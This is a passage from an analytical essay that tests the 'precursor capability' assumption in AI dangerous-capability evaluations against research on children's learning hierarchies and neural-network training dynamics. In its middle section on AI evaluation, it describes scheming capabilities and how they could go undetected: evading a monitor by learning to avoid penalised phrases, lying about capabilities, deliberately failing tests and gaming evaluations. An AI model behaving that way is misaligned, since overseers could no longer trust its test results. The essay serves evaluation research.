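The last experiment, on cardinality (the number of objects in a set), comes closest to testing whether a prerequisite is necessary. The researchers had identified a lower concept they thought children needed before they could learn the target concept and skill. Seven preschoolers were taught the lower concept first, and eight went straight to the target. Of the seven, five had some success with the target concept and six with the skill. The one who failed at both had hardly learned the lower concept. Seven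 of the eight who went straight to the target learned almost nothing.

The remaining child mastered both the concept and the skill. This child had the best score on the pretest and seemed to have picked up the lower concept while taking it. If so, the child is not an exception to the hierarchy. Gagné said the same of bright pupils who seem to skip a step. But the researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the result, and they would need to test the lower concept again after the lessons to confirm it.

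The sample is also very small. If each child has probability $q$ of learning the target without the lower concept, all seven will fail with probability $(1-q)^7$, which is still 5% when $q$ is about 0.35. So at the usual 5% level, the experiment rules out only that more than about a third of such children could learn the target from this lesson without the lower concept. The claim that the lower concept is necessary is a reasonable hypothesis for a larger study.

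### When experts put the steps in the wrong order

All these experiments start from an order that specialists proposed, and specialists can be wrong even about familiar material. Algebra courses usually teach pupils to solve equations before giving them story problems, on the plausible reasoning that a pupil has to turn the story into an equation and then solve it. If so, equation solving is a component of solving story problems, and nobody who fails the equation should be able to solve the matching story problem.

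Kenneth Koedinger and Mitchell Nathan tested this belief in *The Real Story Behind Story Problems* (2004). They gave high-school algebra students the same problems in three forms. The first is a story, such as one where a waiter works 6 hours, adds $30 in tips and has $102 in all, and the student has to find the hourly wage. The second states the problem in words without the story (some number times 6, plus 30, gives 102). The third is the equation, $6x + 30 = 102$. In the first of their two studies, 76 students solved 66% of the story problems, 62% of the problems in words and 43% of the equations.

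If 66 students in 100 solve the story and 43 solve the equation, at least 23 solve the story but not the equation, which is over a third of everyone who solves the story. A teacher who took failure on equations as proof that a student couldn't solve such stories would be wrong about all of these students.

Instead of writing an equation, many students worked backward, subtracting 30 from 102 to get 72 and dividing by 6 to get 12, or guessed a wage and adjusted it. Students did nearly as well on the version without a story, so knowing about waiters and tips was not what helped. Koedinger and Nathan concluded that beginners had trouble reading algebraic notation but could handle the relations between the quantities when the problem stated them in English.

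Teachers can misjudge which problems students will find hard. In a 2000 study, Nathan and Koedinger asked 105 elementary, middle and high-school teachers to rank problems by how hard students would find them. The teachers tended to expect symbolic problems to be easier than verbal ones, as textbooks assume. High-school teachers, who had the most training in mathematics, made the worst predictions, and middle-school teachers made the best. Nathan and Koedinger called this an expert blind spot, meaning that people fluent in a notation underestimate how hard it is to learn. The finding applies to any precursor task that specialists choose because it looks simpler to them than the dangerous task.

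The order reverses again with harder problems. In 2008 Koedinger, Martha Alibali and Nathan reported that two samples of college students, like the high-school students, did better with stories than with equations on simple problems. When the unknown appeared twice, they did better with equations.

Working backward, the informal method that made equations unnecessary for the waiter's wage, can fail on a discount problem. If someone pays $34 for a pair of shoes after a 15% discount, a student looking for the original price might work backward by adding 15% to $34, which gives $39.10. That is wrong because the shop took 15% off the original price, which the student doesn't know yet. The equation $x - 0.15x = 34$ takes the 15% from that unknown price. It simplifies to $0.85x = 34$, which gives the correct price of $40.

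So a lower skill can be unnecessary for the easy version of a task but much more important for the hard version. Even for the discount problem, though, the college results show only which form students found easier. A student who can't solve the equation can still try $50, see that 15% off leaves $42.50, and try lower prices until one leaves exactly $34. This is tedious for a person, but a short computer program could check every price up to $100, cent by cent, almost instantly.

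## Precursor tasks in AI evaluation and the origin of their assumption

People who design tests for AI models have to judge which skills come before a dangerous capability, but they usually have no model with that capability to check their judgement against. High-school teachers make the same kind of judgement when they rank algebra problems, and they can find out from their students' answers if they got the order wrong.

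### From a harm to a test

Barnett and Thiergart reconstruct the usual procedure from AI companies' safety plans. For models that do not exist yet, evaluators:

1. work out how a future AI system could cause harm;
2. decide which capabilities would appear before the ones that the harm requires;
3. design tasks that test for these precursor capabilities;
4. try to get the current model to do the tasks;
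5. stop development or deployment if a model ever succeeds, until sufficient precautions are in place.

Suppose the harm is that a model working as a programmer inside a company plants a back door in the company's software. Basic programming, which Barnett and Thiergart give as an example of an earlier capability, would be useless as a precursor task today, because every leading model would pass. Evaluators need a task closer to the harm, such as hiding a flaw in a fifty-line program so that a reviewer misses it. But a model could fail that task and still succeed in a real attack, because a reviewer can read fifty lines closely but might miss the same flaw in a change of five thousand lines.

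### Zones leading to a red line

Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, state the dependence between capabilities more strictly than most. They describe precursory capabilities as "but for" skills, simpler skills without which an action is impossible. They arrange these skills in zones that lead to a red line, a level of risk they consider unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The table gives one or two capabilities from each zone.

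| Zone | The system can |
|---|---|
| 1 (farthest from the red line) | reason about the fact that others can affect it |
| 2 | reason about exactly what oversight others have over it |
| 3 | reason about the need to undermine that oversight |
| 4 | achieve its goals covertly, and lie about its capabilities |
| 5 | do these things under strong oversight |
| 6 (nearest) | game evaluations without anyone noticing |

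Pistillo and Stix argue that capabilities in later zones cannot exist without their precursors in earlier ones. They say that a system cannot reason about the need to undermine others' oversight unless it can first reason that others can affect it. This seems right, but mostly by definition, which is the objection Phillips and Kelly raised against learning hierarchies. The danger also lies in undermining oversight, which a system may be able to do without reasoning about it. For example, a model trained with a monitor that penalises certain phrases may learn by trial and error to avoid them, without reasoning about who is watching. It would then evade oversight while failing the tests for the first three zones.

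Zones 4 and 5 raise a different problem. The order presumably holds, since a model that can act covertly under strong oversight can also do so under weak oversight. But it may give little warning, because a small improvement could carry a model from one zone to the next. A model that can lie about its capabilities can also deliberately fail the test for that ability, so a failed test is least trustworthy in the zones where it matters most.

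Pistillo and Stix compare the model to a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief needs skill with locks, which requires precision and familiarity with tools, which in turn require being able to hold a tool. Pistillo and Stix then say that a thief with locksmithing skills is more effective than one without, which is a weaker claim than that the skills are necessary. A thief without them could still empty the vault by bribing a guard for the combination. Treating a helpful skill as a necessary one blurs the difference between positive transfer and prerequisites, as Gagné also did.

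Pistillo and Stix present the scheming example only as an illustration. They recommend that others develop it into a network whose arrows show which capabilities causally depend on which others. Such a network would effectively be a learning hierarchy, so researchers could test each arrow by counting exceptions, as education researchers did with pupils. Apollo Research has since tried to check its own precursor tasks.

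They also recommend a response to a precursor that is milder than stopping. A developer would tell a government AI safety institute as soon as internal tests found the capability, and the institute would guard the information more closely the nearer the zone was to the red line. They contrast this with existing practice, citing OpenAI, which released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 and published its safety documentation, the system card, on 8 August. A false alarm does much less harm if it triggers a confidential report than if it halts a training run, so evaluators using this scheme can set their tests to go off early. Missing a capability altogether does the same harm in either case.

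### What has to be true

Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind forecasts of this kind. They can be put as questions:

1. Have evaluators thought of every way in which the next models could cause harm?
2. Do the tasks measure the precursor capabilities?
3. Does a model need the precursor capabilities to develop the dangerous ones?
4. Have evaluators got the model to show all it can do on the precursor tasks?
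5. Is the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability large enough, and testing frequent enough, to catch the precursor in time?
6. Are developers tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data and training methods as well as computation?
7. Can evaluators forecast future capabilities accurately from the results?

The third question is the necessity assumption and the fifth is the warning gap. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development if developers cannot justify such assumptions with very high probability. That standard is hard to meet for seven assumptions at once. If each had a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all seven hold would be only about 70% ($0.95^7\approx 0.70$). The assumptions are probably not independent, but the necessity assumption, which Barnett and Thiergart think is impossible to justify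 rigorously at present, deserves a probability much lower than 95%.

In a second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) compare three cases. In the intended case, evaluators detect the precursor capability in time to prepare for the dangerous one. In the second, the gap between the two is smaller than evaluators expected, and an AI system gains both between one test and the next. In the third, the system gains the dangerous capability without the precursor. More frequent testing helps in the second case but not in the third, where the assumption that the precursor is necessary is false.

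More frequent testing during training also has limits, because a model can become more capable without further training. CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, includes tasks in which a model exploits buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write more data into a block of memory than fits. In the original tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of them. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software and tools through which a model works, and the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. An evaluator who had set a warning threshold of 50% would have judged the model far below it after the original tests, and the model would then have passed it through better scaffolding alone.

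In-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from material in its prompt, causes a similar problem. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system partly competent at several components of a dangerous task might acquire the missing parts this way. The time between the warning and the dangerous capability would then be the length of a conversation, too short for any schedule of tests during training to catch.

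These objections matter less for misuse than for a model that acts on its own. To assess misuse risk, evaluators need to find only what malicious users could get the model to do, and they may have advantages those users lack, such as a version of the model without safety training.

### What the companies' frameworks now rely on

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish policies on severe risks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that under most of them, developers compare test results with set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the earliest policies, and their approaches have since diverged.

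When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. The current version (Google DeepMind, 2026) defines an alert threshold as one designed to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. This requires the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level to exceed the interval between tests. The company may test more often, or move the alert threshold, if the rate of progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is no longer adequate.

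The framework also contains a necessity assumption. Google DeepMind sets its critical levels by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause it. If an assessment finds that a model has reached none of these levels, the company treats the risk as acceptable, because the model should lack the capabilities the harm requires. The set may be minimal for the paths the analysts foresaw, but a model could cause the harm by another path without having every capability in the set.

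If a model reaches an alert threshold and Google DeepMind concludes that the model is still far from the critical level, the company may update the threshold. This is reasonable if the threshold triggers too early. But Barnett and Thiergart warn that once a test gives a worrying result, companies will be under pressure to argue that the science is too immature to justify slowing down. An outside reviewer would need to see the evidence for moving the threshold to tell whether the company was correcting a premature alert or giving in to that pressure.

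In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels", which cover significant risks that may arise below the critical levels. Reaching one is partly an early warning and partly a danger in itself, so it triggers safety measures even if the model never reaches a critical level.

Anthropic has moved further from its original approach. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's 2023 policy, its first, defined capability levels and the protections each required, and committed the company to pause if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level. Barnett and Thiergart note that this version discussed the safety buffer explicitly, while the 2024 version relied on it only implicitly. In 2024 the company planned reports attesting that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, and its documents on autonomy described some test tasks as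 "simpler precursors". Pistillo and Stix collect precursors from those documents, including navigating computer systems, accumulating resources, exploiting software vulnerabilities and deceiving people.

Anthropic acknowledges in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its recommendations for the industry therefore call for a strong argument that a system is safe, but leave open how a developer makes that argument. This avoids committing to a precursor that may turn out to be unnecessary, but it does not avoid inferring from a model's failure on tests that it lacks a capability. For AI systems that might sabotage their developers' work, Anthropic expects the first arguments to rely heavily on the systems' limited capabilities, and someone still has to show those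 limits with tests.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be applied without a precursor task. One way to meet it is for AI progress to double in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In Anthropic's example, computation and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold increase. At double speed, one year would bring two years' growth, or 81-fold. Measuring this acceleration requires no theory about which skills come first. But a company that waited until it observed the acceleration would have no warning before it began, which is presumably why the threshold also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects. Anthropic adds that it may be sensible to set earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding protections.

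Barnett and Thiergart read OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, as relying on a buffer only implicitly. Pistillo and Stix draw on that framework and OpenAI's later model documentation to list components of autonomy, including problem solving, understanding of programming, and self-replication. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three categories of capability, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Three months later, The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

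On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) preliminary evidence that its model Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest run on hold, according to The Next Web. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. The company said that, with suitable tools, Astra could discover new vulnerabilities and attack a wide range of well-defended targets with little human direction.

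Both announcements concern the same model and the same threshold, so the two weeks between them measure how long OpenAI took to become confident, not how far apart two capabilities were in training. The episode is therefore better evidence about the reaction time $r$ in the condition $t_B-t_A>\Delta+r$ than about early warning. OpenAI began responding before it was certain, which shortens $r$, but the pause and the new monitoring came when the model was already at or very near the threshold.

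Taken together, the companies' frameworks rely less than Pistillo and Stix's zones do on the assumption that one skill requires another. Pistillo and Stix observe that the companies' thresholds are levels of capability and not necessarily causally related skills. An alert threshold can be a lower mark on the same scale, with no separate prerequisite skill, as when a teacher worries about a pupil's final examination after a poor practice paper. This requires the scale to measure the right thing and progress along it to be gradual enough for the next test to detect.

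### Did the assumption come from research on learning?

The papers that discuss the assumption most directly show no sign that it came from Gagné. Pistillo and Stix cite no research on education or child development, and neither do Barnett and Thiergart in their second paper, where they mention human learning only to warn that AI systems learn in very different ways and may therefore have unfamiliar abilities. Google DeepMind lists the documents behind its framework in a footnote: a British government paper, material from METR, other companies' policies, and publications of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

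A missing citation is stronger evidence that a source was not used when the writers cite widely. A company policy with a handful of footnotes would probably not mention Gagné even if its writers had studied him. Pistillo and Stix cite American rules for laser products and X-ray machines, as well as agreements on sharing intelligence. They also say where their idea of a precursor came from, so their silence on learning research is better evidence that they did not use it.

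Even so, all of this evidence dates from 2024 or later. Shevlane and colleagues' *Model evaluation for extreme risks* and Anthropic's first policy appeared in 2023, and later citations cannot show what those earlier writers had read. Even complete reference lists would not rule out indirect influence. Gagné's ideas entered course design, and anyone who learned fractions before algebra at school has followed a prerequisite order without needing to read about learning hierarchies.

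If evaluators had borrowed directly from Gagné's field, they would probably have borrowed its methods too, most obviously counting exceptions, allowing for errors in the tests, and checking whether an apparent link is only a difference in difficulty. Barnett and Thiergart raise the possibility of an alternative route, but they reach it by thinking about AI systems and don't mention the pupils who had already found such routes.

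### Other places it may have come from

The best-documented source is nuclear engineering. Pistillo and Stix write that event-tree analysis inspired their concept of precursory capabilities, and they cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition of an event tree. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. Suppose that a pipe breaks once in a thousand years on average, the emergency pumps then fail one time in a hundred, and the backup fails one time in ten. The path on which everything fails has a probability of

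$$\frac{1}{1000}\times\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{10}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

per year. Each failure is necessary for this path to end in damage, since the reactor is safe if any one of the systems works.

But the failures are necessary only on that path. A power cut can also endanger a reactor, and engineers draw a separate tree for it, in which the pipe never breaks. A precursory capability in Pistillo and Stix's sense is necessary on every path, which an event tree cannot show. Engineers can also draw their trees from the plant's blueprints, but nobody has an equivalent plan of how a model's capabilities depend on one another.

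Nuclear engineers also study accident precursors, but they use the word in a different sense. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor escaped serious damage. In March 1979 a similar sequence at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted part of the core. The Davis-Besse event was a precursor because it revealed a weakness that the two plants shared, but it was not a prerequisite, since the core at Three Mile Island would have melted whether or not a valve had stuck in Ohio. Airlines and aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for the same reason. A near miss is a reason to act, but a year without one does not prove that flying is safe. An AI evaluator who relies on a model's failure at a precursor task is inferring safety from the absence of a precursor,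 which this tradition doesn't support.

Security analysts also divide attacks into stages. In 2011 three analysts at Lockheed Martin, an arms manufacturer, described computer intrusions as a "kill chain" of seven steps and argued that a defender could stop an attack by breaking any one of them. AI developers' safety frameworks use similar reasoning, though they may not have taken the idea from there. Google DeepMind starts from paths to harm, and Anthropic defines its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons by the work a team would need to do, from design to dissemination.

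Stages of an attack are components, so failure at one stage blocks an attack that has to pass through it. But the attacker does not need to get every component from the model. Anthropic's lower threshold for such weapons concerns models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, who also have their own skills, other software and perhaps hired help. A model that fails the test for one stage could therefore still make an attack possible for someone who can already do that stage. In this respect at least, a failed test is stronger evidence that a model cannot carry out an attack alone than that it cannot help a capable user do so.

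The safety buffers point to a third source, the smooth trends that developers observe as they train larger models. A buffer in units of effective computation makes sense only if a given increase in computation brings a roughly predictable increase in capability. OpenAI has lately proposed a common scale for such increases. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian news report, describes the company's proposal that developers should prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability. OpenAI treats perplexity as the nearest thing to a measure of a model's "IQ". Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text:

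$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A model that gives each correct piece a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. One that gives it 1/10 has a perplexity of 10.

A trend like this can justify a forecast without any claim that one skill requires another. If every model so far has gained a certain dangerous skill only below some level of perplexity, a developer whose model is far above that level has reason to expect that it lacks the skill. This is only a difficulty order, so it could fail for a model with unusually good training in one narrow field. A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes in long tasks. If a task has 20 independent steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task about 1% of the time. At 95% per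 step it succeeds about 36% of the time, and at 99% about 82%.

The remaining possible source is common sense about learning, which is the hardest to document because people rarely cite it. The examples in AI papers give some evidence of it. Pistillo and Stix support their definition with the example of a thief who must first hold a tool. Barnett and Thiergart doubt the assumption, but they still suggest that basic programming is likely to come before covert back doors, and they cite no study in support. Readers accept both examples because they fit how people learn a trade. The teachers in Koedinger and Nathan's study relied on the same kind of common sense when they expected equations to be easier than story problems.

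The documents support, at most, a mixed origin for the assumption. The list of capabilities probably comes from attack analysis, and the idea of a buffer from scaling trends. The strict claim that precursors are necessary has one acknowledged source, in nuclear engineering, but may come more from common sense.

### Machine-learning research that does cite human learning

Other machine learning researchers have openly borrowed from human learning. In *Curriculum Learning* (2009), Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues started from the observation that people and animals learn much better when examples come in a meaningful order, from simpler to more complex. They connected this with schooling and with shaping, which trains animals in small steps.

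In one of their experiments, neural networks learned to sort pictures of rectangles, ellipses and triangles. Some networks first trained on an easier set that contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Networks that spent half of their training time on the easier set did best. Those that went straight to the full set also learned the task, but made more errors. The easier pictures helped but were not necessary, like the intermediate puzzles in Clements and colleagues' trial with preschoolers.

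Mayee Chen and colleagues stated the analogy even more directly in *Skill-it!* (2023), proposing that language models, like people, learn interdependent skills in a natural order. In their experiments, they looked for pairs of skills in which training on one reduces the training needed for the other. This is again a claim about positive transfer, which is all a developer needs in order to reduce training.

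## Reasons AI training might weaken or preserve prerequisites

The curriculum experiments show that easier material can speed up a network's training. An evaluator who trusts a failed precursor task needs a claim about necessity, and if the support for it comes from human learning, the argument has four premises:

1. The harder task contains the easier one.
2. A learner cannot learn the whole task without having its parts.
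3. A test of the easier skill shows whether the learner has it.
4. An order that held among the learners studied so far will hold among the next ones.

If a harder skill contains an easier one, an accurate test showing that an existing model lacks the easier skill is enough to rule out the harder one. The premise about learning matters for early warning about future models. The premise about the next learners matters whenever evaluators rely on an order they saw in earlier learners.

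### What the task requires

The written procedure for long division includes subtraction, whether a person or a model carries it out. The premise that a task contains its prerequisite skills depends on the task itself, so it applies to models better than the other premises do. It fails when the task can be done another way, and models may have more alternative methods than pupils.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI evaluators should say what they mean by a capability. They describe models from educational testing in which the designer decides whether a question requires every skill on its list or any one of them. This is the same as choosing between "and" and "or" links in a hierarchy.

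Jo and Wilson use 3 + 4 − 1 as an example of a question that requires both addition and subtraction. But a child can answer it by starting at three, counting up four fingers and counting back one. The testing models account for such a child with a "guess probability", which doesn't distinguish shortcuts from luck. This is a problem for safety because a shortcut, unlike a lucky guess, works every time.

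Some theories of AI capability make prerequisites necessary by definition. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), a skill counts as acquired only when the model has learned all its prerequisite skills on the level below and at least one concept associated with the skill itself. Such theories therefore cannot show whether real models acquire skills without their prerequisites.

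Tools weaken the premise further. A language model that cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers can still get the product by writing a one-line program, if the surrounding software will run it. The multiplication then happens outside the model. Containment holds for the model together with its tools, so evaluators need to test the two together.

Memorisation can also replace a procedure. There are 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers and 81 million ways to add two four-digit numbers, so a model could pass a test of two-digit addition by recall but could hardly pass a test of four-digit addition that way. If a model passes the precursor test by recall, the result is a false alarm, which is the safer kind of error. If it passes the harder test by recall, whether the missing prerequisite matters depends on the danger. A model can recite a working recipe for a poison without knowing the chemistry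 needed to derive it, but it needs more than recall to attack a network that nobody has described in print.

### How people and models learn

It is plausible that people must learn the parts of a skill before the whole, for two reasons. First, they can keep only a few unfamiliar things in mind at once. A pupil who has to work out 15 − 12 on his fingers in the middle of a long division is likely to lose his place, and practice at subtraction frees his attention for the new procedure. Second, people learn from lessons, which teach one thing at a time and explain it in terms of what came earlier, so a teacher who says "now subtract" while explaining long division assumes the class already knows how.

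Neither fact is about division, and neither carries over directly to a language model. In pretraining, each adjustment changes all the parameters at once to reduce the error on a whole batch of mixed text. If skill $i$ bears on a share $p_i$ of the text, the total error is roughly

$$\ell=\sum_i p_i\,\ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the error that comes from lacking skill $i$. Each skill pulls on the parameters with a force that depends on $p_i$ as well as on how hard the skill is. The model can get a passage of number theory wrong and still improve at fractions in the same step. It has limits of its own, such as a fixed number of parameters, but nothing obviously like a pupil losing his place.

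A model may learn a complex skill before a simple one if the complex skill appears more often in its training data. Suppose that a simple skill takes 1,000 examples to learn and comes up once in 100 million words, while a complex skill takes 100,000 examples and comes up once in 10,000 words. The model would need 100 billion words to learn the simple skill but only one billion to learn the complex one.

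Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on this idea. They conjecture that what a network learns comes in discrete chunks, which they call quanta, and that each is either learned or not. A well-trained network learns the most useful quanta first, and how often they come in useful follows a power law:

$$p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

In the simplest version of the theory, every quantum needs the same number of examples, so the order in which a model learns quanta depends only on their frequency. The theory explains why average error falls smoothly as a model grows while particular abilities appear suddenly, because the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps.

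They tested the idea on an invented task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network receives a string of 100 bits and has to report whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even. The subtasks are equally hard and none depends on another, but with $\alpha=0.4$ the hundredth most common appears about 1/630 as often as the most common. The networks learned them roughly in order of frequency. An evaluator who treated earlier subtasks as prerequisites for later ones would get a false hierarchy, as with models that differ only in overall strength.

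The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 predictions made by the smallest Pythia model and grouped them into clusters that seemed to draw on the same skill. Cluster sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 expected from the theory, and they estimated the uncertainty to be at least 0.2. On most pieces of text, performance improved at several model sizes instead of all at once, which fits the theory only if most predictions draw on several quanta. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory and concludes that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel.

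The theory also treats quanta as independent, so it leaves prerequisites out. Michaud and colleagues concede that a hierarchy of dependent quanta might make more sense. The theory is therefore not evidence against prerequisites, but it shows that a reliable order can arise without them. This matters to evaluators, who often make a precursor task by simplifying a real one. The simplified version may be rarer in the training text than the original, so a model might learn it later. For example, people publish accounts of real attacks on computer networks, but few write about hiding a flaw in a fifty-line exercise.

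### One skill waiting for another

Sometimes a skill seems to improve quickly only after another has been learned, which looks even more like dependence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, call this the domino effect. They trained a small network on two unrelated tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The network began to improve rapidly on the rare task only once it had learned the common one. The rare task took about twice as long to learn, although the difference in frequency would suggest ten times as long.

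Their explanation is that the tasks compete. Many training methods adjust each parameter by an amount that hardly depends on the size of the error signal, so the stronger signal decides the direction of almost every adjustment until it fades. In their simplified model, $u_i$ is the part of skill $i$ still to be learned, and

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j+N_0},$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed and $N_0$ stands for wasted effort. If $N_0$ is zero and the first skill is ten times as common, it follows that $u_1=u_2^{10}$. By the time the network has learned 20% of the rare skill, it has learned 89% of the common one.

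The equation can also distinguish competition from dependence. With both tasks in the training data, the network reaches 90% of the rare skill after 1.9 units of time. Without the common task, it takes 0.9. If the common skill were a prerequisite, removing the common task would slow or prevent learning of the rare skill.

Liu and colleagues add that composition can produce the same effect when one task actually uses another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists both causes among the competing explanations for why networks learn skills in sequence, but we cannot tell which is responsible from the sequence alone.

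The size of the gap also depends on the training method. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the delay before a model learned a rare skill grew in proportion to the skill's rarity under plain gradient descent. Under a method that uses only the sign of each error signal, the delay stayed within about a factor of two, however rare the skill. Adam, a widely used method, fell in between. A developer who measured a comfortable warning gap under one method could therefore lose much of it by switching to another.

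### Why networks may still learn the parts first

Nothing so far shows that a network can learn a complicated whole without its parts. There is a good theoretical argument that it often can't, and the clearest version is in *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021).

Take a list of inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, each of which is +1 or −1 at random, and train a network to compute one of two targets from them:

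$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3\qquad\text{or}\qquad x_1x_2x_3.$$

Gradient descent makes small changes that reduce the error, so it can learn a pattern only if a little of that pattern already helps. A pattern helps if its product with the target, averaged over all inputs, differs from zero. Multiplying the first target by $x_1$ gives $1+x_2+x_2x_3$ (because $x_1^2=1$), which averages 1. Multiplying the second target by $x_1$ gives $x_2x_3$, which averages 0.

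| Pattern | Average product with $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | Average product with $x_1x_2x_3$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | 1 |
| Any other product | 0 | 0 |

With the first target, the network can find $x_1$ right away because it is one of the inputs. It can then combine $x_1$ with the other inputs to find $x_1x_2$, and then $x_1x_2x_3$. These three terms are the steps of the staircase. With the second target, no single input or pair of inputs gives any information about the target, so the network has to find the right three together.

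The three-input example is only an illustration, since networks can learn a product that short without help. Thirty inputs contain only 4,060 sets of three. They contain about 30 million sets of ten, but someone who finds the ten inputs one at a time has to check at most 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 candidates. Abbe and colleagues trained the same five-layer network on both versions of this ten-input problem. It learned the staircase almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order of length, but made no real progress on the single product.

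This is the best theoretical support for the premise that a learner needs the parts, because here the learner succeeds with them and fails without them. However, the proof assumes independent, uniformly random inputs, a special "regular" kind of network, and layer-by-layer training. The experiment used a more ordinary network and ordinary training. The result also applies to only one kind of learner, since anyone who knows the target is a single product can find it from a few dozen examples by solving simultaneous equations.

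Abbe and colleagues' definition of a staircase requires that, for every product in the target with two or more inputs, the target also contain *some* product with one input fewer. The target $x_3+x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3$ therefore qualifies, as does the one above. Six staircases lead to a product of three inputs, one for each order of adding them, and more than 3.6 million lead to a product of ten. So a network needs some staircase, but one that learned the target through $x_2x_3$ would fail a precursor task that tests for $x_1x_2$.

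The steps also have to be in the training data. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) found that, on an invented task, networks sometimes had to train on a broad range of material to learn one narrow skill. This happened when the skills depended on one another in a hierarchy and the broad material supplied a curriculum. If the same is true of language models, a developer cannot easily produce a dangerous specialist model by training from scratch on specialist text. However, general pretraining already supplies many of the steps.

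A second line of theory concerns how a network's error falls during training. Error often stays level for a long time, drops sharply and levels off again. During a plateau the network is near a saddle point, where the error surface is flat but curves downward in only some directions. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, show why several kinds of network pass from one saddle to the next. At each saddle, a smaller network of the same design could compute the same function, and each drop brings one or a few more units into use. These units are neurons or, in the kind of network that language models use, attention heads.

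In the simplest case, a two-layer linear network, each component of the task starts at a tiny strength $\varepsilon$ and grows like $\varepsilon e^{s_k t}$, where $s_k$ measures how strongly that component ties inputs to outputs in the training data. If $s_1=2$, $s_2=1$, and both components start at 0.001, the second has reached only about 0.03 when the first reaches 1, so the network learns them one after the other. If both start at 0.1, the second has already reached 0.32 by then, and the stages overlap. If $s_1=s_2$, the network learns both at the same time, with no stage in between.

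The separation therefore needs small starting weights and unequal components. Zhang and colleagues find that networks with large random starting weights generally don't go from saddle to saddle, and that networks of tanh neurons, a common type, probably don't either. They analyse the dynamics only for two-layer networks and conjecture about deeper ones. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* covers deeper networks, but its results concern only how training leaves the first saddle, and it suggests without proving that the rest of the sequence follows.

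A larger problem for evaluators is that "simple" has a different meaning in the saddle theory than it has when we call subtraction simpler than long division. In the theory, a simple solution is one that needs few units, and in the linear case the network learns the strongest component in the data first. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) finds the same in a simplified attention model, which learns the most prominent remaining feature each time. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that measures of how complex a function is cannot be used to rank tasks by complexity. The saddle theory therefore gives a reason to expect stages, but little reason to expect that they match an evaluator's list.

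### What a failed test reveals

Jo and Wilson argue that treating a test-taker's errors as random slips is fairly reasonable for people, but that current AI systems systematically break this assumption. They write a model's score on a question as

$$\text{score}=\theta+s(x)+r(h)+g(c)+\dots+\epsilon,$$

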